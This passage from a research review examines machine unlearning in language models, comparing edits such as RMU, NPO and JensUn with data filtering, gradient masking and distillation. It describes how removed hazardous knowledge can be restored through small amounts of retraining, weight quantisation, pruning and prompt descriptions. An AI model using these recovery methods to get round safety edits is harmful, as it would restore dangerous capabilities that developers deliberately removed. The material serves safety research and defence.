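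Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The base model answered 68.4% of the questions about years correctly. RMU reduced this to 33.0%, and retraining on other years raised it to 64.3%. With the 25% expected from guessing subtracted from both scores, the retrained model scored about 91% as high as the base model (39.3 points against 43.4). However, the edit also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 56.8%, more damage than Deeb and Roger allowed.

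A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret. If facts were each hidden in a different place in a model, retraining on some of them might not expose the rest. To check whether their test could detect well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger made a model that contained some, much as the National Archives made its own test tapes. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so unlearning did not change the layers that had learned them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

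### Unlearning and refusal training

Developers also train models to refuse certain questions, and nobody expects this to remove the answers. To find out whether unlearning does, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three edits of the same model, Zephyr-7B, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The edits were RMU, ordinary refusal training and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is related to gradient ascent and treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP's biology questions, where the base model scored 64.4%.

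| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the edit | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Answer read from the activations at the best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| After training on ten unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After removing the edit's directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Training on ten examples undid most of each edit. The examples came from material the developers wanted the model to keep, such as general biology, so they could hardly have taught it the answers. RMU, which Łucki and colleagues considered the strongest unlearning method of the time, was the easiest of the three to reverse. Unlearning did make the answers harder to read from the activations than refusal training did. But activations show only what the model is computing at that moment, and the later rows show that the weights still held the answers.

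Later findings are more mixed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal-style training was far easier to reverse than unlearning when the new training text resembled the removed text in form. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to unlearn facts about celebrities, then trained it on 1,000 general instructions and their answers. Between 14% and 33% of the forgotten answers returned, depending on the unlearning method. That is much less than Łucki and colleagues recovered, and some of it may be chance, because the score started at zero and random changes in the model's answers could only raise it.

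### Relearning from harmless text

Further training on text about the same subject can also bring back content that the text does not contain. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a model on the Harry Potter novels and then made it unlearn them. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the edited model answered "Emily". They then trained it on passages from the novels, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger" again. After light unlearning, this training recovered the missing name in more than 70% of tests, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

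They also trained a model to memorise an excerpt from one of the Harry Potter novels, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn the excerpt. They then trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione written by another language model. The facts contained no text from the excerpt, but the model again reproduced parts of it word for word.

Hu and colleagues used lists of first names to study how this happens. They trained a model to memorise lists in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then used gradient ascent to unlearn the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the beginnings of the lists, which stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After the longest relearning, the model completed the pair in 100% of tests if it had originally appeared seven times, 97% if it had appeared five times, 23% if three times, and 0% if once. Gradient ascent had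 made both names unlikely without removing the association between them, so making "Anthony" likely again also made "Mark" likely.

In the same experiment, lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and gibberish restored it in 9%. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to the removed content. Some of the same researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a larger benchmark, BLUR.

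Yoon and colleagues challenged that conclusion. In BLUR, the related and unrelated texts differed in length, so the models had not received equal amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of training steps and took each model's best score during training, training on the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" restored Harry Potter answers about as well as training on text about Harry Potter did.

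They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. They tested this on a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then been made to unlearn ten of them. The removed content was the full names of those ten, which the model had to give when told where and when each author was born. They then compared two kinds of relearning text. One asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the other asked for the full names of different authors.

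After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining the model on questions about the same authors did not restore any of the removed answers, even though the questions contained the authors' names. Retraining on questions about different authors restored the answers after a few updates. Those questions could not have supplied a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so this is strong evidence that some of the removed content remained in the model.

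Yoon and colleagues explain that unlearning had suppressed the stock words of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the name that follows. Retraining on other authors made those words likely again, and the names came back with them. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before a long run of unlearning, the same relearning no longer recovered the names. The "Anthony Mark" result may have a similar explanation, since "Anthony" was the word that usually came before "Mark".

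### Rounding the weights

Some edits fail without any further training. People often round a model's weights to a small set of values so that it will run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this rounding, known as quantisation, can restore unlearned content. For a weight $w$ in a group of weights, and a precision of $N$ bits, the rounded value is

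$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in the group is 1, and unlearning changes another weight from 0.300 to 0.310. At 4 bits, the rounding step $\Delta$ is 0.125, and both the old and new weights round to 0.250, so the edit disappears. At 8 bits, $\Delta$ is about 0.008, and the weights round to 0.297 and 0.313, so the edit survives. A sufficiently large change, or a small one that crosses a rounding boundary, would survive at 4 bits too.

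Unlearning usually makes small changes to a model because developers want to protect its other abilities. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. The unlearning benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined use rates of at most $10^{-5}$. Llama 3 8B's original training used a peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, at least 30 times higher.

When the training objective included a term to protect other knowledge, the edited models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits raised this average to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed little. In one test on the Harry Potter books, 4-bit rounding raised the figure from 13% to 89%.

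Rounding uses no text about the removed content, so the content it restores must have been in the edited model. Someone who rounds a model only to make it smaller can also undo an edit by accident. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by unlearning with a higher learning rate, but this risked damaging the model's other abilities. Even a version that changed only selected parts of the model gave unstable results. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed a method to resist relearning, but left its resistance to rounding for future work.

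### Why small changes undo the edits

One explanation is that an edit depends on a small part of the model. Łucki and colleagues searched for the weights most responsible for each edit and deleted them. In the model edited with RMU, deleting 0.9% of the weights raised accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%. In the model edited with NPO, deleting 2.0% raised it from 29.5% to 40.4%. Deleting weights adds no knowledge, so the remaining weights must still have held much of what the edits suppressed.

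*Beyond Forgetting* gives further evidence that RMU works by masking content. When the researchers replaced RMU's random vector with a direction associated with truthfulness, Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP still fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and its performance on a separate test of truthfulness improved. Many different strong signals may therefore be able to mask the content without removing it.

Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers in the model's internal vectors. They estimated a neuron's influence on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

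$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability of the answer. Neurons with positive scores support the answer and those with negative scores suppress it. If unlearning removed a fact, the positive scores should shrink. With most methods, the negative scores grew more than the positive ones shrank, as if the model had learned to block the answer while keeping most of what produced it. The evidence is indirect, because the formula estimates the effect of a small change to one neuron and the model's neurons act together.

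Another explanation is that unlearning may end in a sharp minimum, a setting of the weights where almost any small change steeply raises the loss that unlearning tries to reduce. If it does, a small change to the weights brings the content back. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, therefore argue that testers should examine nearby settings of the weights as well as the edited model. They illustrate the problem with a small image classifier, not a language model. Developers can use sharpness-aware minimisation to look for a flatter minimum, but Xiao and colleagues found that its benefits against relearning were small and inconsistent, so sharpness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

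Xiao and colleagues' own account is about directions in the activations. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Principal component analysis finds these directions, $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and orders them by their variance, $\sigma_k^2$. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. The share of the edit that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is

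$$r_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\;v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\;v_k\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets measure how far a change goes in the direction $v_k$. A value of 1 means that relearning has completely reversed the edit in that direction, and 0 means that it has had no effect there. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. The minor components changed little during unlearning, but relearning reversed a smaller share of what had changed.

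A simplified model of training predicts this pattern. After $T$ steps of relearning,

$$r_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose that $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one with a hundredth of the variance. After five steps, relearning has reversed 92% of the edit along the dominant component and about 2% along the minor one.

This could explain why training on one fact brings back another. Similar texts share dominant components, so training on any of them pushes the activations back in much the same directions. It would also fit Yoon and colleagues' finding about sentence form.

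The prediction uses a linear approximation and assumes that the relearning text shares its dominant components with the removed text. Xiao and colleagues tested the account by designing edits that avoided the dominant components. After retraining on other facts, models edited this way scored 31.6% on the WMDP computer-security questions, compared with 36.9% when the edit avoided the same number of middle-ranking components. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest.

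### Faces and names

After unlearning, vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can fail to name a person in one kind of test but name them in another. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They chose ten celebrities the model recognised and tried to remove three while preserving the other seven. In one test they added a hint that did not identify the person, such as "He is a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams" for the football manager Alex Ferguson. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the model named the person correctly, for the base model and five of the methods.

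| Model | Unlearned people | Unlearned people, with hint | Preserved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.3 | 89.7 | 81.1 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 40.6 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 15.0 | 40.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.9 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.1 |

The hints recovered many names from models edited with RMU and SLUG, but they also helped the base model, so part of each gain probably came from the hint itself. They had no effect on models edited with MMUnlearner or HFRU. HFRU, which changes only the part of the model that processes pictures, comes from the same research group.

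After the RAZOR edit, the model named the unlearned people in only 6% of pictures. But when Lin and colleagues asked it whether a picture showed the person in question, it answered yes in 93% of cases. This may not show that the model retained the knowledge, because the right answer seems always to have been yes, and a model that always answered yes would have scored even higher.

Retraining on pictures of the unlearned people restored their names for most unlearning methods. With SLUG, 1% of the pictures, or about a dozen, reversed more than 80% of the unlearning effect. MMUnlearner resisted best, weakening substantially only when the retraining used at least half of the pictures. The base model had written the answers used for retraining, so the edited model could have relearned the names from them. A dozen pictures are few for learning three faces, but only a comparison with a model never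 trained on these people could show whether the edited model recovered the names or relearned them.

Retraining the model on as many as 1,000 pictures of unrelated subjects did not bring the names back. The model named the unlearned people even less often and got worse at naming the people it was supposed to remember. Ten examples had revived Zephyr's biology answers, but those examples may have been closer in subject and form to the removed material than the unrelated pictures were to photographs of celebrities. The result counts against the stronger claim that any further training will revive unlearned content.

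### Small models and familiar facts

Most of these experiments used open models with three to nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Outside researchers cannot round or edit the weights of a model that its developer keeps private, although some companies sell further training as a service. It is unclear how size would affect the results. A larger model may store a fact in more places, making the fact harder to remove, but it may also be easier to remove one fact from a larger model without damaging others.

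The researchers also tended to choose facts that the models knew well. Lin and colleagues accepted a celebrity only if the base model recognised that person in more than 400 pictures. Deeb and Roger chose facts the base model already did well on, and their results changed when they used facts it had learned only recently. They briefly trained a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, this time without restricting either step to half of the layers. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. Since guessing gives at least 25%, those two methods left little that the test could find.

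An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that the birthdays could be recovered. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they discovered that some invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they corrected the data, the birthdays could no longer be recovered. They suspect that brief extra training changes a model only superficially and is therefore easier to undo, so benchmarks built on invented facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. But Yoon and colleagues recovered the names of invented authors, so recently learned facts can sometimes be recovered after an edit.

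Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate recovery in another way. A model can choose 1975 from four years by giving it only slightly more probability than the others, which might not be enough to produce the date without seeing the options. Hu and colleagues found that relearning after RMU easily restored multiple-choice answers but did not effectively restore the model's ability to complete sentences.

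Deeb and Roger's method also cannot test whether unlearning removes a skill, such as programming, because it requires items where learning one does not help with the others. Practice on one programming problem usually helps with the next.

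## The case that content can be removed for good

Every edit described so far was made to a model that had already learned the content. A developer who instead filters the content out of the training data has nothing to remove afterwards. If the filtered data neither states nor implies a fact, the model meets Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, and no probe can find a trace of the fact in it.

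Anyone with the weights can still teach the content to a model trained on filtered data, as they could to any other model. The case for lasting removal is therefore that teaching it takes about as much training as it would if the model had never seen the content. The strength of that case depends largely on how much a real filter misses.

### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without texts about hazardous biology.

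Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. A small classifier reads the others and drops only those about hazardous biology, so an ordinary article that mentions pathogens can stay. The strong version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering adds less than 1% to the computation.

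A model can do well on the standard multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not appear to decline.

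The filtered models also resisted relearning when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on texts about hazardous biology. Over 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, they were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an edit that scrambles a model's activations on chosen material. Altering the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the other version of the test, so the models may only have become better at guessing.

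The relearning took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, since the benchmark they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Their test may also overstate how well the filter works, because the blocklist came from the same documents that they used for relearning. Texts that cover the subject in other words might expose gaps in the filter that these documents could not.

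Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it never learned if someone supplies that information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary of a scientific paper at hand, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence they tested, alone or combined, withstood further training when the model was also given the summaries.

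The result may not extend to every kind of content. Other researchers had filtered abusive and toxic text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a few documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere in its training data.

### Filtering single words

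When a useful article contains a few unwanted sentences, a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep those sentences. Even a few sentences can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, with medicine as the content to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

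A classifier marks each medical token in the training data. The developer can then use loss masking, which lets the model read these tokens without training it to predict them. A stricter method, called removal, replaces each marked token with a placeholder so that the model never sees it.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, they look for the smaller amount $C'$ at which

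$$L_{unfiltered}(C')=L_{filtered}(C)$$

where $L$ is the loss on medical text. The slowdown is $C/C'$. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. In other words, the token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model that had received one seven-thousandth of the training. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model explained that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

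Although the filtered models had learned little about medicine, a simple classifier trained on their activations could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one trained on the unfiltered model's activations.

The relearning result was less dramatic than the slowdown. Rathi and Radford trained each model on biomedical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, every filtered model needed more text than the model edited with RMU: only 1.5 times as much for document filtering, 3 times for loss masking and 13 times for token removal.

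### Confining the content to a few weights

Both kinds of filter depend on labels, and a mislabelled document teaches the model just as a permitted one does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn the content but confine it to weights that they can delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, divides the weights into a large group, $\theta_{retain}$, and a small one, $\theta_{forget}$. To remove biology, it follows these rules during training:

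- Text labelled as biology changes only $\theta_{forget}$.
- For text labelled as something else, $\theta_{forget}$ is set to zero, so the model learns to manage without it.
- Unlabelled text changes all the weights.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_{forget}$ to zero permanently.

The method tolerates missing labels because unlabelled biology text tends to change the weights that already handle biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the content to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training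 data. Leakage was also lower in larger models, though the largest tested had only 64 million weights.

They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much biology text each version needed to predict biology articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 |
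| Filter that also drops medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

Biology made up 3.7% of a data set of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million tokens. Relearning biology after gradient masking took about two thirds as much biology text as the whole data set contained, which is close to starting again. The filtered models also serve as controls for RMU because they were never trained on biology. Under the same training, the RMU model needed about a seventh of the text to catch up, so RMU must have left something in the weights that made biology easier to relearn.

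Training with gradient masking took about 5% more computation to reach the same level on other subjects. The model's resistance to relearning may also come partly from its being slightly worse in general, since late in relearning it behaved much like a model trained less fully on filtered data.

### Copying a model without its residue

A copy of an expurgated book omits the removed passages and carries none of the traces they left in the original. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's outputs. The student learns to behave like the other model, but should not inherit information that remains in that model's weights and never appears in its outputs.

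An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the case that content can be removed for good. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model almost perfectly. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both behaved as if they had never learned Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned it much faster, while the other took about as long as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern when the removed content was multiplication and division.

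The two students behaved almost identically before relearning, so the difference must have been in their weights. The experiment is strong evidence that edits leave residue, but it also shows a way to remove it. A developer can unlearn the content from a model in the usual way, then distil the result into a fresh one. In some cases these fresh models relearned the content about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the student also copies the edited model's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less with RMU than with the other edits, probably because RMU had removed less of the content and done more damage to addition and subtraction.

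Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation. If $\theta$ stands for the edited weights and $N$ for random ones, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

$\alpha$ sets how much of the edited model to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. The model is unchanged when $\alpha=0$ and starts over completely when $\alpha=\beta=1$. Raising $\alpha$ slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest, the method matched perfect filtering with 60–80% as much computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

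Those results come from models with about 100 million weights and content that is easy to separate, such as Korean from English. On Gemma 2 2B, a publicly released model, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by nearly five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

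### Working against the content during training

A filter only withholds examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also train the model to be bad at the filtered subject while it is still learning everything else. They too chose medicine. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training data, then used the most medical part of what they had removed for gradient ascent. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes this text less probable. In simplified form, the step is

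$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{medical}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{medical}$ is the ordinary training loss on the medical text, $\eta$ the current learning rate and $c$ the strength of the suppression.

They measured resistance with PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. They applied RMU to the model already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column shows what editing adds to filtering.

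| Weights (millions) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required about 20 times as much text as filtering alone and 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU. Its advantage grew with each increase in model size, while the model's loss on general text rose by only 0.01. Performance declined more on biology than on general text, but less than on medicine.

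Surprisingly, gradient ascent works here, although it is the crudest of the unlearning methods and often ruins a finished model. When Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six alternatives in a small model, it gave the best balance of general performance and resistance to relearning. They suggest that ordinary training repairs the damage to other subjects as it occurs. At most model sizes, suppression that began 60% of the way through training resisted relearning better than suppression from the start, but it tended to do more harm to the model's performance in biology.

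Glarou and Jaggi found that DETER's advantage over token filtering was weaker when they tracked the probability that the models gave to correct answers on medical questions. By the end of relearning, the two larger DETER models were still worse at medicine than models with document filtering, but no worse than those with token filtering.

Even the best result, two million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. DETER made relearning require more training but did not come close to preventing it, since every method in the table eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss.

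### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study resisted 300 million tokens of further training, while those in Glarou and Jaggi's study caught up with the unfiltered model after 100,000 tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi mainly tested how well it predicted the text of medical papers, where most words don't convey medical facts.

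Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 tokens in a paper are ordinary wording and 5 carry medical facts.

| Model | Loss on wording | Loss on facts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.10 |
| Filtered | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.30 |
| Filtered, after a little training on papers | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.10 |

The filtered model now matches the unfiltered one on average loss, although it has learned almost none of the missing facts. It has mainly learned how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model lacked this advantage because the researchers measured its loss before any training on PubMed.

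Shilov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also measured text loss, yet their filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens of retraining. Those models were trained and tested on Wikipedia, so they had little new style to learn, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's models were trained on educational web pages and tested on research papers. The comparison is imperfect because half of Shilov and colleagues' retraining text was about other subjects, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that would reach the target fastest.

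Model size probably doesn't explain the gap directly. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, filtering became slightly easier to undo as the models grew, so one would not expect it to be harder to undo in a model seven times larger. But size did limit their choice of test, because models as small as theirs often score near chance on exam questions even without filtering.

The subject may also matter. Medicine overlaps with biology, diet, sport and everyday life, so a filtered model is still trained on plenty of material that helps with medical text. Questions about hazardous biology often depend on particular findings in specialised papers, and learning one finding doesn't reveal the next. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers could tell these explanations apart by measuring both text loss and question accuracy while retraining the models.

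The choice of filter and training procedure can also change the result within one subject. Relearning medicine from PubMed took nearly nine times as much text after token removal as after document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's. A single figure for how much retraining it takes to undo filtering would therefore be misleading.

### An edit that mostly held

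Most developers can't retrain a large model for every removal request, so a lasting edit would be more useful than a better filter. The best candidate is JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the removed facts and to keep its old answers to other questions.

That sounds like ordinary refusal training, which is easy to reverse. The difference is in how JensUn measures the distance between the model's predictions $P$ and the target $Q$. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

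$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives the target word a probability $q$, the size of the push on its outputs is $2(1-q)$ with the KL divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JensUn's measure. At the start of unlearning $q$ is small. For $q=0.001$, the push is about 2 with the KL divergence and 0.007 with JensUn. The edit therefore begins gently, and the developer can continue for longer before the model's other abilities suffer.

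Singh and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 3B with 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials, the eruption of Krakatoa and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They asked each question in many wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every wording. By this measure, the original model could answer 76% of the questions. The table gives the percentage it could answer after 400 steps of unlearning, and after further training on either unrelated facts or related ones, such as facts about other volcanoes.

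| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated facts | After neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with protection | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| "No idea" with KL divergence | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In a harder test, they trained the edited model on the removed facts about two of the five subjects and asked about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the model had known these three subjects about as well as the whole set before the edit, it recovered roughly a fifth of what it had lost. Deeb and Roger's edited models recovered nearly everything in a similar test. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which restored content after many earlier edits, brought back none of the facts.

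The length of the unlearning seems to have been crucial. When JensUn ran for only 200 steps, later training on neighbouring facts raised the score from 0 to 23%. Singh and colleagues also unlearned five wordings of each question, and Yoon and colleagues had already found that varied wording and a longer run made an edit harder to undo. The success may therefore be due as much to thorough training as to the new measure of distance. The side effects were modest. On 4,000 questions about neighbouring events, the model refused or gave a garbled refusal 4.2% of the time, though the rate was 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

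The comparison with Deeb and Roger needs care. They used multiple-choice questions, which may exaggerate recovery, whereas Singh and colleagues asked the model to produce the answer itself. Their held-out questions were also about different events from the retraining questions, which may have made the hidden answers harder to reach. When they retrained the model on ten questions about Salem and tested it on the other ten, it answered only one correctly. But even a model that could recover 40% of the answers would get one or none right about 5% of the time in a test of ten questions. JensUn is good evidence that some edits resist the relearning that undid earlier ones, at least for obscure facts in models of this size.

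### Filtering in a released model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model than any in these experiments, and announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

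The removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking from one model to the next. The new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal.

One possible explanation is that Moonshot filtered too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the launch announcement that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed material only from that later training, the model would still have whatever the base had learned about cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, as did Rathi and Radford.

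The skill may also have come from permitted material. According to Maier, Moonshot trained the new model much more by trial and error, across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at writing programs and finding faults in them will probably get better at attacking them too, even if its training data doesn't describe any attacks. Or the filter may have missed much of what it was meant to remove.

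If late filtering was the problem, removing the same material from the base model's training data should lower the score much further. If the skill comes from programming in general, even a perfect filter would leave most of it in place, unless the developer was willing to make the model worse at programming. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, or how much more training it would take to regain the lost 9.5 points.

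## The case that removed content can be rebuilt from what the model keeps

Moonshot's filtering may have achieved little, because a model that programs well can work out attacks that were absent from its training data. Some researchers think this problem extends far beyond hacking. They argue that even a perfect deletion may make no difference if the model's remaining knowledge implies the deleted item, because the model or its user can then reconstruct it.

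### Removing the tiger

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate the argument with three animals. They call simple features axioms, and the concepts that a model builds from them theorems:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. "Big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras, and "cat" has to stay because the developer has no objection to cats. A user can then explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the base model, $\hat M$ the edited model and $x$ a question about tigers, the claim is

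$$\hat M(\text{description}+x)\approx M(x)$$

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for cases where a description in the prompt lets a model rebuild removed content. Retraining the model without that content doesn't prevent this, because a model that never saw a tiger still has the concepts used to describe one. They conclude that the developer would also have to filter prompts and answers. They expect such filters to be imperfect, partly because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

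The paper reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given summaries of papers they had not been trained on. But a model can recover only what it can infer from the description. A model told that a tiger is "a big, striped cat" can infer that it has a tail, but not that tigers live in Asia and swim well. The user also has to know what a tiger is to describe it, so the user supplies part of the recovered content.

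### Counting the deletions in a small family

Reconstruction needs no description from the user when the model already knows other facts that imply the deleted one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter goal for such cases, which they call deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules and $U$ the facts that an edit removes. The deductive closure $\Omega(K,\mathcal{R})$ contains every fact in $K$ and everything that follows from them, however many times one has to apply the rules. An edit deeply unlearns the fact $k$ if

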